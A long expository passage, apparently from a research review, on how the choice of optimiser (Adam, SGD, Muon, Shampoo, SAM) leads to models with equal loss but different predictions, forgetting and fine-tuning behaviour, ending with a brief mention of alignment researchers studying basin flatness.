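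A version of Adam with one shared scale for all the weights had an average error of 0.201 and an effective rank of 5.4. Singh also tried sharing the scale only within each row, which respects the rotation but still gives different rows different step sizes. This reduced the error to 0.461, about 30 per cent of the way from Adam to the fully shared version. The rest of Adam's disadvantage therefore comes from the uneven step sizes, which speed up the growth of weak directions. Respecting the rotation does not guarantee a good result, since Shampoo also respects it and did worse than Adam at four of the five matrix sizes when Singh used a fixed damping setting.

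Muon's equal treatment of all directions can help here. Muon recovered the matrix better than gradient descent when the true matrix had exactly rank 3, but worse once more than about 4 per cent of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries) lay outside the three main directions. In that case Muon also fits the weak directions, which gradient descent leaves almost untouched. Adam did worse than both throughout.

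On real data, the effect on test error was less consistent. Singh used the optimisers to fill in missing values in aerial and satellite images with many colour bands. On two scenes, with step sizes chosen from the training data alone, gradient descent had a lower error on the missing values than Adam in every run at the same training loss. With the best step size for each method, which one had the lower error depended on the scene. The two methods still fitted different matrices on all four scenes, even at very small step sizes. The distance between Adam's matrices and gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between the matrices from two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes.

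Transformer attention layers have the same symmetry, because a head's scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation within each head. With SGD, the two copies stayed together apart from rounding error. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their weight-matrix products differed by 56 per cent. Adam also separated rotated copies of LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a frozen model. But when Singh trained these adapters on text, the two copies' losses on held-out text differed by only about 0.0008 nats.

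## Equal test error, different functions: forecasting and sequential learning

Singh's rotated adapters reached almost the same loss on held-out text with different weights. Networks with such similar loss may still differ in how they treat unusual inputs, what decisions their predictions lead to, and how they change with further training.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If held-out error is the only criterion, the choice among these models is arbitrary, and the chosen model may fail after deployment. Models can also fail because low test error conflicts with the desired behaviour. In that case, two models trained the same way should fail the same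 way, whereas models from an underspecified procedure can fail differently.

Having many possible weight settings is not enough to cause underspecification. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 transformers with very different weights agreed on 99.2 per cent of test predictions on average. Their disagreements looked like small, independent errors around one shared function.

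### How equal error can hide disagreement

Suppose the true values on four days are 20, 24, 18 and 22. One forecaster predicts 22, 22, 20 and 20, and another predicts 18, 22, 20 and 24. Both are wrong by 2 every day, so they have the same error by any standard measure. Yet their predictions differ by 4 on both the first and last days, and the root-mean-square difference between them is 2.83, which is larger than either forecaster's error. They also disagree about which of those two days will have the higher value, which matters to anyone who acts on the ranking.

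In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimiser leads to disagreements of this kind. They trained networks to forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks, meaning how much each price moves in a day. Each network received a stock's volatility on the previous 100 days and predicted the logarithm of the next day's volatility.

They used fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, which read the days in order and keep a running memory. They trained each architecture with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each of the twelve combinations. They then trained each combination 13 times and tested it on 564,795 observations from May 2020 to December 2024.

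The error score is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target, so always predicting the average would score about 1. The twelve combinations had mean scores between 0.5747 and 0.5905. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.5751, and a linear model using average volatility over the past week, month and quarter scored 0.5671, better than any of the twelve. The networks therefore found little useful structure that a linear model could not.

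The twelve combinations form 66 pairs. After correcting for the number of tests, Cortesi and colleagues could reject equal error for only 7 of them (35 before the correction). The other pairs may still differ in error. Convolutional networks trained with SGD scored 0.0157 worse than those trained with Adam, but the SGD runs varied so much that the test did not detect the difference. It did detect a gap of 0.0018 between fully connected networks trained with Adam and Muon, whose runs were more consistent.

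A separate test checks whether two mean scores lie within a chosen margin of each other. With a margin of 0.005, which is less than 1 per cent of a typical score, 31 of the 66 comparisons passed. With a margin of 0.001, none did. About half the comparisons therefore show positive evidence of a close tie, but not all 59 in which the earlier test found no difference.

### Measuring the distance between predictions

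To compare two learned functions f and g directly, Cortesi and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the N held-out observations:

D(f, g) = √( (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ).

Repeated runs with one optimiser also differ, so the distance between optimisers needs a baseline. Let W_A be the average distance between two runs with optimiser A, W_B the same for optimiser B, and C the average distance between a run with A and a run with B. The ratio is

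R = C / ((W_A + W_B)/2).

For fully connected networks, W was 0.0400 for Adam and 0.0119 for Muon, and C was 0.0539, so R was 2.08. The ratio is high partly because the Muon runs were very similar. Dividing by the larger W instead gives 1.35. By this stricter measure, changing the optimiser changed predictions more than repeating the training did in nine of the twelve comparisons within an architecture, but the 95 per cent interval excluded a ratio of 1 in only four.

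In a second experiment, Cortesi and colleagues removed more of the randomness by training every combination from the same three sets of starting weights, with the data always in the same order. For each pair of optimisers, the table shows the distance between runs that started from the same weights. This is divided by the distance between runs of a single optimiser that started from different weights, using whichever of the two optimisers gives the larger distance.

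| Architecture | SGD and Adam | SGD and Muon | Adam and Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.3 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Convolutional | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| LSTM | 5.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Transformer | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons, predictions from networks trained with different optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on the transformer, where the two differences were almost equal. Across all twelve, the predictions differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent. Between fully connected networks trained with SGD and those trained with Adam, the typical errors differed by 0.00002 and the predictions by 0.0593.

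Different starting weights can't explain these results, but the order of the data may also matter. For fully connected networks, the distance between Adam and Muon was 0.0548, about the same as before. Its ratio to the distance between Adam's repeated runs rose to 7.8 because those runs differed by at most 0.0070 when the data order was fixed, compared with 0.0400 when both the starting weights and the order varied. The optimiser's effect therefore stands out much less under ordinary conditions, where the order varies.

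Noise in the target also makes the contrast between 17 per cent and 0.7 per cent less surprising. The mean squared error of a forecast is the unpredictable noise plus the squared distance from the best possible forecast. Suppose the noise contributes 0.391 to the mean squared error and two forecasts each lie 0.04 from the best one, in unrelated directions. They then differ from each other by 0.057, or 9 per cent of the typical error, but the typical error of each is only 0.2 per cent above the minimum. When the target is noisy, any source of variation, including a different random seed, can produce different forecasts with nearly equal errors.

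### Response curves, past days and trading

To see how the functions differed, Cortesi and colleagues held 99 of the 100 past days at their average volatility and varied the other from four standard deviations below average to four above. In the convolutional networks, the choice of optimiser changed how the forecast responded to the most recent day, including how much the response flattened for large shocks. The differences between Adam and Muon followed a regular pattern across days and shock sizes in the convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. This test may exaggerate the differences on real data, because volatility tends to stay high or low for several days, so a single extreme day among 99 average ones is unusual.

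The networks also relied on different past days. SHAP, a method that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, showed that LSTMs trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to days in the middle of the 100-day window. The convolutional networks relied mostly on recent days with every optimiser, but differed in the smaller contributions from other days. Volatility on neighbouring days is correlated, so the credit can be divided between them in more than one way.

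The clearest practical difference was in trading. Each day, Cortesi and colleagues ranked the stocks by predicted volatility and divided them into five portfolios, each holding equal amounts of its stocks. On held-out data, the most volatile portfolio had a daily turnover (the share of the portfolio replaced each day) of 16.5 per cent when the predictions came from a fully connected network trained with SGD, and 10.7 per cent when they came from one trained with Muon. The Sharpe ratios (average return divided by its standard deviation, before trading costs) were 0.849 and 0.850. If replacing a holding cost 0.05 per cent of its value, the extra turnover with SGD would reduce the return by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

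In this group of stocks, portfolio turnover was lowest with SGD for convolutional networks and LSTMs and with Muon for fully connected networks, and it barely varied among the transformers. Networks with similar errors can therefore lead to different decisions. But because the portfolios used only one trained network from each combination, the turnover figures do not separate the optimiser's effect from chance variation between runs.

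### Whether the optimiser is the cause

Each optimiser had its own settings, even in the runs with identical starting weights. For fully connected networks, the weight decay was 0.91 with Muon, 0.01 with Adam and 0.0018 with SGD, although a given value does not have the same strength under different update rules. With identical starting weights, the convolutional network made 7 passes through the data with SGD and 50 with the other optimisers. The final training losses also differed, at 0.439 with SGD and 0.450 with Muon for the fully connected networks. The experiment therefore compares whole training recipes, of which the update rule is one part.

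Changing only the step size can alter a network's predictions almost as much as changing the optimizer. Cortesi and colleagues took a fully connected network trained with SGD and continued training for 20 passes, once with the same step size and once with a tenth of it. The two resulting networks' predictions differed by 0.0555, compared with 0.0593 between SGD and Adam.

This test also provides some evidence about width. With the smaller step size, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose from about 29 to 85 and the training loss fell further, while with the original step size the eigenvalue stayed about the same. The original step size had apparently kept the network out of sharper regions, much as in the ReLU regression experiments. But the smaller step changed both the sharpness and the course of training, so the test cannot show that sharpness caused the predictions to change. With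 Muon, however, reducing the step size in the fully connected network led to lower sharpness than leaving it unchanged.

None of these experiments varied the width of the minimum while holding the rest of the training fixed. Width could also be a consequence of the function that training reaches, as Mason-Williams and colleagues argue. The forecasting results support the view that the training recipe determines which of several functions with similar error a model learns, but they do not show that flatness is the cause.

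### Forgetting earlier tasks

Pascanu and colleagues argue that research on optimisers has focused too much on speed. They think even the work on flat minima, which concerns the kind of solution training reaches, has been too narrowly focused on generalisation to data from the training distribution. They want researchers to design optimisers for other properties, such as sparse weights or the ability to learn a new task without forgetting an old one.

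Their main example is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what a network learned from earlier ones. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that multiplies the gradient of each weight matrix by other matrices estimated from past gradients. Unlike AdamW, Shampoo accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together.

They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. For each of ten random seeds, all three optimisers began from the same weights. They tuned each optimiser separately and stopped training on each task according to its test error. After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks. In a network with 100 hidden units, Shampoo's features also had the lowest effective rank, meaning most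 of their variation lay in fewer directions.

Pascanu and colleagues attribute both results to SGD treating each weight independently. If several weights can correct the same error, SGD changes all of them and overshoots, and later steps have to undo the excess. They suggest that this unnecessary movement spreads the features over more dimensions. Shampoo would avoid some of that movement, leaving more of the network free for later tasks.

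In another experiment, a network learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through the data for each pair. With Adam, the final network was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, the network also forgot, but it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

The evidence linking low rank to less forgetting is weaker than the evidence that the optimisers differ in forgetting. In the experiment with digit pairs, the features of different classes were more alike with Adam than with Shampoo. Features that point in similar directions tend to occupy fewer dimensions, so this result hardly fits the idea that compact features protect against forgetting. In the shuffled-pixel experiment, final average accuracy depends on both how well the network learned each task and how much it forgot. Pascanu and colleagues stopped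 training at the best test error for each task and therefore attribute Shampoo's lead to less forgetting, but they do not report whether the optimisers reached the same accuracy at that point.

They present these experiments as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution. Their other illustration is an existing method, Powerpropagation, which produces sparse networks by replacing each weight with a power of a new variable. If a positive weight θ is written as φ², a small gradient step on φ changes θ by an amount proportional to θ. With equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 therefore moves only a hundredth as far as a weight of 1, so small weights tend to stay small. An optimiser can have the same effect without the new variable by scaling each update by the size of the weight.

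Pascanu and colleagues discuss an objection that follows from this equivalence. If rewriting the weights can produce the same bias, there may be no need to put it in the optimiser. They reply that using the optimiser is sometimes more convenient, particularly for a large pretrained model whose architecture is already fixed.

### Equal accuracy before merging, different accuracy after

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Meets Task Interference*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained image model CLIP on each of eight tasks, using either AdamW or Muon. The copies' average accuracy on their own tasks differed by only 0.23 percentage points between the optimisers. For each optimiser, the researchers then merged the eight copies by adding up their weight changes, scaled by a common factor. The merged model was 70.3 per cent accurate with AdamW and 75.3 per cent with Muon.

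Muon also helped when one model learned tasks in sequence. After training on 20 successive groups of classes from ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings and other renditions of objects, the model's accuracy across all classes was 68.4 per cent with Muon and 64.9 per cent with AdamW.

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to Muon spreading its updates more evenly across directions. To a first approximation, a weight change ΔW alters an output by its inner product with the output's gradient J. The size of this change is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the sum of the singular values of J. An update with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same Euclidean size as one with 2, 0, 0 and 0, but its largest singular value is half as large, which halves the upper bound on how much it can change another task's outputs. In the fine-tuned models, the effective number of directions in the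 weight changes averaged 15 with AdamW and 172 with Muon.

Pascanu and colleagues attribute reduced forgetting to lower-rank features, while Liu and colleagues attribute it to higher-rank weight changes. Features and weight changes are different things, so the two explanations could both be right, but neither study tests them against each other. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau, 2026) supports the distinction between learning and forgetting with a similar comparison in a language model. Accuracy just after each task was almost equal, but there was much less forgetting with Muon, although this benefit was absent on a second benchmark.

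### Width and forgetting

The width of a minimum affects forgetting more directly than it affects test error, because further training moves the weights. For example, the two-weight network a·w·x computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), with an output of 1 for x = 1. If a new task changes the label to 2, one gradient step of size 0.01 raises the output to 1.02 from the flatter setting, but to 2.00 from the sharper one. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore forget at very different rates, and sharpness helps predict which will forget faster, so the rescaling objection has less force here.

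Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, turned this into a general estimate. If learning the second task moves the weights by Δw, the loss on the first task rises by about ½ΔwᵀHΔw, where H is the Hessian at the first minimum. This estimate is at most ½λ‖Δw‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, and it reaches that limit only if the weights move in the direction of highest curvature. If the movement is spread evenly over all directions, the trace of H predicts the rise better than λ does.

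They tested the idea on MNIST with shuffled pixels, comparing combinations of dropout, learning rate and batch size that favour wide minima with combinations that don't. The table shows how much of the first task the network forgot after learning the second.

| Training on the first task | Second task: favours wide minima | Second task: does not |
|---|---|---|
| Favours wide minima | 1.61 | 4.77 |
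| Does not | 12.45 | 19.37 |

Training on the first task had the larger effect, as the estimate suggests, if the second task moves the weights about equally far in each case. But the settings that favour wide minima also affect how far the weights move. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that the wider minima tended to have smaller weights and so lie closer together. The table therefore shows the combined effect of lower curvature and shorter movement.

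*Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) kept the first task fixed and varied the second. Only 12 of 30 second tasks caused forgetting above a set threshold, and the final loss on the first task ranged from 0.063 to 1.891. If the first minimum was equally sharp each time, as the study assumes, its curvature cannot explain this range, so the distance and direction in which the second task moves the weights must also matter.

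Evidence from language models is also mixed. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports that models forget a task less when training on it ends in a wide minimum. But in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), adding a search for flat minima to Muon only moderately reduced the forgetting that Muon caused during fine-tuning.

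## Language models with equal pretraining loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to particular tasks with much less data. Developers usually choose the pretraining settings that give the lowest loss on held-out text, which is a good rule only if models with equal pretraining loss perform equally well after fine-tuning.

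A wide minimum would have to help language models in a different way than it helps image classifiers. A language model that trains on most of its text only once has nearly the same loss on training text and held-out text, so a wide minimum can do little to reduce the generalisation gap. Width could still affect which features the model learns, or how much it forgets when fine-tuning changes the weights.

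### Artificial text with a known lowest loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used artificial text to match the pretraining loss of different models. They generated the text with a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which moves between hidden states and emits a word from each), and OPT, an existing language model. Because they knew the true probability of every masked word, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar. Models close to this limit make almost the same predictions, so later differences between them must come from how they compute those predictions.

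The later tasks were to predict hidden structure, such as a symbol in the grammar's parse tree. In most comparisons, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the model's features and left the model's own weights unchanged. The table shows results for a transformer with 235 million weights, trained normally or with an added objective designed to harm performance on the later tasks. The lookup table is an imaginary model whose features are the true probabilities.

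| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Harmful objective added | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss, but its features are the least useful. On a third task, normal training gave 55.7 per cent accuracy and a Hessian trace of 8.0, while the harmful objective gave 50.2 per cent accuracy and a trace of 19.3.

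In two other comparisons, accuracy also rose as the trace fell. When pretraining continued after the loss had levelled off, the trace kept falling, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov text. Among models of different sizes with almost the same loss on the grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, and accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent.

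Pretraining loss cannot explain these differences, since it barely changed. It is less clear that the width of the minimum explains them, because each comparison also changed something else. The harmful objective was meant to spoil the features, and may have raised the trace as a side effect. Larger models may have better features for reasons unrelated to curvature. Continued training is the cleanest comparison, but the features could improve over time for reasons other than the falling trace.

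### Why SGD keeps moving at a minimum

Liu, Xie and colleagues also proved that SGD moves towards flatter solutions after it has reached the lowest pretraining loss. This happens because even a perfect model cannot predict the next word with certainty, so the gradient from each example is not zero and SGD keeps making small random moves.

The two-weight network can illustrate this. Suppose the model assigns a word the probability 1/(1 + e^(−aw)), and the word's true probability is 0.73. The loss is lowest wherever aw = 1. Let g be the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it does not. The gradient with respect to (a, w) is g times (w, a), so a step of size η changes a to a − ηgw and w to w − ηga. Squaring the new weights and subtracting shows that each step multiplies a² − w² by 1 − η²g².

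At a minimum of the loss, g² averages 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197. With η = 0.01, the difference a² − w² therefore halves about every 35,000 steps. Starting from (2, 0.5), the weights drift towards (1, 1), and the trace falls from 0.84 to 0.39 while the average prediction hardly changes. In a classifier that fits every training label, g would approach zero and the drift would stop.

In the general theorem, the random moves are largest in the directions of highest curvature, because the covariance of the gradients equals the Hessian when the predicted probabilities are correct. Over about 1/η² steps, where η is the step size, SGD therefore behaves like gradient descent on the trace of the Hessian, restricted to the set of minima. The proof assumes these minima form a smooth surface and the step size approaches zero. The theorem is also about SGD, whereas the experiments used AdamW.

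Another theorem links flatness to useful features in a very simple language. Each sentence contains equal numbers of left and right brackets, and a one-layer transformer has to predict a hidden bracket. Two ReLU units can do this by counting which kind is one short. Many random units can also solve the task, but their positive and negative contributions partly cancel, which raises the trace. The flattest solution avoids this cancellation. With its features, n examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), to learn to count the imbalance between left and right brackets in any string of the same length. The units have no bias, as in the XOR networks whose flattest solutions all generalised.

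### Higher loss, better results after fine-tuning

On natural text, models are usually far from the lowest possible loss, and settings that change basin width tend to change the loss too. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which noisier training tends to find wider basins and less noisy training deeper ones.

Weight decay can raise pretraining loss and still improve the fine-tuned model. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from two families, with up to four billion weights, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. One model had a billion weights and was trained on 140 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, its pretraining loss was 2.609. Values of 0.3 and 1.0 raised the loss to 2.621 and 2.706, but both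 gave noticeably better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and 0.3 gave the best.

They offer three possible explanations for why stronger weight decay helped. It made information such as the topic of a text easier to read from the features with a linear classifier, lowered the rank of the attention matrices, and narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. None of the three is a measure of sharpness. Weight decay can reduce sharpness, as it does in the two-weight network, but these experiments do not show whether that is why it helped.

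Yano, Kiyono and colleagues did measure sharpness in *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Yano and colleagues kept it constant after a short warm-up and compared this with six schedules that lowered it. Some models also went through mid-training, an extra stage on selected data before fine-tuning. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule in each column. Scores are benchmark averages, in points.

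| Model and training | Change in loss before fine-tuning | Change in score before fine-tuning | Change in score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
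| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In the smaller model, lowering the learning rate made the Hessian trace two to three times as high. Across the schedules, the correlation between the trace and the score after fine-tuning was −0.71. With only seven schedules, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

In both studies, the model with the higher pretraining loss did better later, so a lower loss cannot explain its advantage. The comparisons still do not isolate the effect of width, because a model with a higher loss may resemble one that stopped training earlier. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune.

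### Wider minima at the same loss

To test this possibility, Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights with either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned them on five datasets covering code, mathematics, instructions and music. They measured forgetting by the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. Because a model can avoid forgetting by learning little, they tried many fine-tuning learning rates and compared runs that had learned the new data equally well.

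For the 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens, learning to write code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM. Before that, SAM's pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or slightly worse.

They then compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss before fine-tuning, and SAM still led to less forgetting, so slower training cannot account for its advantage. On three of the datasets, the AdamW models began to forget more once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving.

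They also measured the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, which Mirzadeh and colleagues use to estimate forgetting. This curvature was lower in the SAM models and in models pretrained with higher learning rates. The estimate of forgetting was usually too high, especially after long pretraining, so it is better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. Even with the lower curvature, the SAM models may have forgotten less partly because their weights moved less.

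Adding random noise to the weights avoids part of this difficulty, because the researchers choose the strength of the noise instead of letting fine-tuning determine how the weights move. The SAM models again lost less performance. They also lost less when the researchers stored each weight in four bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors.

This is the strongest evidence here that width itself reduces forgetting. The pretraining loss was matched, the method targeted curvature, and the measured curvature fell. But the experiment does not isolate width, because SAM can also affect other properties, including the rank of the features.

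Less direct ways of lowering sharpness had similar effects. Higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting even when they raised the pretraining loss. Shortening the learning-rate decay at the end of training also reduced forgetting. The pretraining loss was lowest when the decay took up 20 per cent of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5 per cent, the shortest period tried. This agrees with Yano and colleagues' results, but the models again differed in pretraining loss.

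SAM takes about twice as much computation per step as the standard method, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end of training. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open model that had already been trained on four trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard method. The average benchmark scores were 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without. The drop in benchmark performance after fine-tuning was smaller with SAM, by 31 per cent for one mathematics dataset, 22 per cent for another and 35 per cent for instructions. SAM did not reduce forgetting for the music dataset, and Watts and colleagues do not establish why.

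### Changing the optimiser between stages

Forgetting also depends on the fine-tuning optimiser, even when two runs start from the same pretrained weights, and so with the same pretraining loss and width.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained two copies of GPT-2-small, one with AdamW and one with Muon. They then fine-tuned each copy separately with each optimiser on instructions, mathematics and code. Using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning gave the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. Llama-2-7B, a larger model pretrained with AdamW, also forgot less when they fine-tuned it with AdamW than with Muon.

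They attribute this to the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. AdamW led to sparser activations than Muon, with more of their size concentrated in a few entries. For example, the layer inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1. If an update changes every weight by at most 0.01, as an Adam-like step does, it can change an output by at most 0.01 for the first input and 0.02 for the second. Adam-like updates therefore do less damage to a model with sparse activations. A Muon step instead limits the update's largest singular value, so its maximum effect depends only on the input's length and is the same for both inputs.

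In their approximation, forgetting is proportional to the average squared change that the update causes in a layer's outputs on pretraining data. They prove that, under this approximation, training on the new task with an optimiser from the same family as the pretraining one causes close to the least forgetting possible for a given gain on that task. The proof assumes that each optimiser shapes the activations as they observed, and that the curvature of each layer depends only on its inputs. In this account, forgetting depends on how the curvature lines up with the update, so the total width of the minimum is not enough to predict it.

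A lower pretraining loss did not guarantee a better result after fine-tuning when each model was trained with a single optimiser throughout. The Muon model reached a pretraining loss of 2.974, compared with 3.010 for the AdamW model. Before fine-tuning, its loss on the mathematics data was also lower, at 3.200 against 3.510. After fine-tuning on mathematics, however, the Muon model had a slightly worse balance between learning and forgetting.

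Liu, Wang and Zhang suspect that models trained with Muon memorise examples before fully learning their patterns. When they trained models on a mixture of normal and randomly shuffled text, those trained with Muon recalled the next token with 65.0 per cent accuracy on the shuffled text and 88.9 per cent on the normal text, compared with 55.8 and 90.1 per cent for those trained with AdamW. This is an effect of the optimiser, and the experiment does not connect it with width.

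Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, attribute the mismatch to the different norms behind Adam and Muon, which give the weights different structures. Updates from the other optimiser disrupt that structure, and stronger updates disrupt it more. They pretrained two models of 561 million weights, one with each optimiser, and matched them on a benchmark score but not on pretraining loss. They then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text, either changing all the weights or training only LoRA adapters. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) relative to its value before fine-tuning.

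| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

The best learning rate was lower when the optimisers did not match, which fits the idea that stronger updates do more damage. LoRA, which limits the updates, narrowed the gap between the optimisers for both models. Llama 2-7B scored 57.4 per cent on a mathematics test when Muon updated all the weights and 61.7 per cent when Adam did. With LoRA, it scored about 59.6 per cent with either optimiser.

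Muon also caused more forgetting than Adam in Llama 2-7B. Fine-tuning all the weights on mathematics reduced the average score on common-sense tests from 63.5 to 56.8 per cent with Adam and to 55.4 per cent with Muon. On the mathematics and code tasks, Muon turned the weight vector 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from its original direction as Adam did, measured by cosine distance. This supports the explanation that Muon causes more forgetting because it moves the weights further. Qu and colleagues did not test whether the curvature along the two paths also differed.

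Muon preserved earlier abilities better than AdamW in the experiments on merging and sequential learning, which may seem to conflict with these results. But the merging experiments used CLIP, for which Qu and colleagues also found only a small mismatch. They do not explain why the mismatch is more severe for some tasks than for others.

### Testing flatness after fine-tuning

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the company Baseten, tested whether flatness helps predict the quality of a fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four customer datasets, covering security, leasing, customer support and documents. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and either trained all the weights or used LoRA. An AI judge scored the answers using criteria agreed with each customer. After excluding four failed runs,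 they had 220 results.

Liu, Xie and colleagues measured flatness with the trace of the Fisher information matrix. They estimated it by sampling a token from the model's own predictions, computing the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the squared length of that gradient over 64 samples. The Fisher trace equals the Hessian trace if the predicted probabilities are correct, by the identity used in their theorem, and otherwise only approximates it.

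The Fisher trace fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as theories of SGD noise predict. The effect was strong when all the weights were trained and weak with LoRA. But the trace did not reliably rank the models by quality. The rank correlation between loss and judged quality, computed within each of the four combinations of model and fine-tuning method, ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, so a lower loss generally meant better answers. The trace correlated more weakly with quality in all four combinations, and in one of them (Llama with all weights trained) sharper models scored higher.

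O'Neill and colleagues describe this as a test at matched loss, but the loss still varied between runs. A stricter comparison used pairs of runs whose losses were within 0.01 of each other. The flatter model scored higher in 57 to 77 per cent of pairs, depending on the group. The clearest result was for Qwen with all weights trained, where the flatter model scored higher in 17 of 22 pairs, with a reported p-value of about 0.008. That group had only 32 runs, so some must have appeared in more than one pair, and the p-value overstates the evidence. Flatness may therefore have a small effect at equal loss, but it does not reliably predict quality.

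The test examined the minimum that fine-tuning reached, using the fine-tuning task. Liu, Xie and colleagues measured the curvature of the pretraining loss before any later training, so the weak result does not contradict theirs. O'Neill and colleagues make this distinction themselves.

The researchers' measurements of nine models before fine-tuning suggest caution in comparing models of different sizes. The correlation between the Fisher trace per weight and judged quality was −0.90, but larger models had a lower trace and gave better answers. Once the researchers accounted for size, the correlation was only about −0.15. Size could also explain the link between flatness and accuracy across model sizes in the artificial-text experiments.

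Flatness was more closely related to how much of its general ability a model kept. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each dataset with AdamW and with Muon, then tested how well it still followed general instructions. On all four datasets, Muon reached a flatter solution, with a trace lower by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, and kept more of this ability, by 9 percentage points on average. Scores on the fine-tuning tasks were about equal.

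Across the eight models, the correlation between the trace and instruction-following was −0.71, but the optimiser changed along with the flatness, so another effect of Muon could explain both the trace and instruction-following. The result also differs from the mismatch experiments if Qwen3, like most open models, was pretrained with Adam. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and Qu and colleagues' results suggest that weaker updates should reduce the damage from a mismatch.

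## Flat directions and internal features: an argument from alignment research

Most of the experiments so far measured the width of a minimum and looked for its effects. In 2022, several researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, asked what makes a minimum wide. If training tends to reach wide minima, and certain internal computations make a minimum wide, then identifying those computations could help predict what a network will learn.

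McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, hoped that such a theory would eventually help predict an advanced system's goals from its architecture, loss function and training data. Rohin Shah gave a similar reason for studying flatness in a comment on Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022). If SGD tends to reach flat basins, knowing which solutions are flat might show whether it tends to produce deceptive behaviour. Shah did not find the evidence that SGD tends to reach flat basins conclusive.

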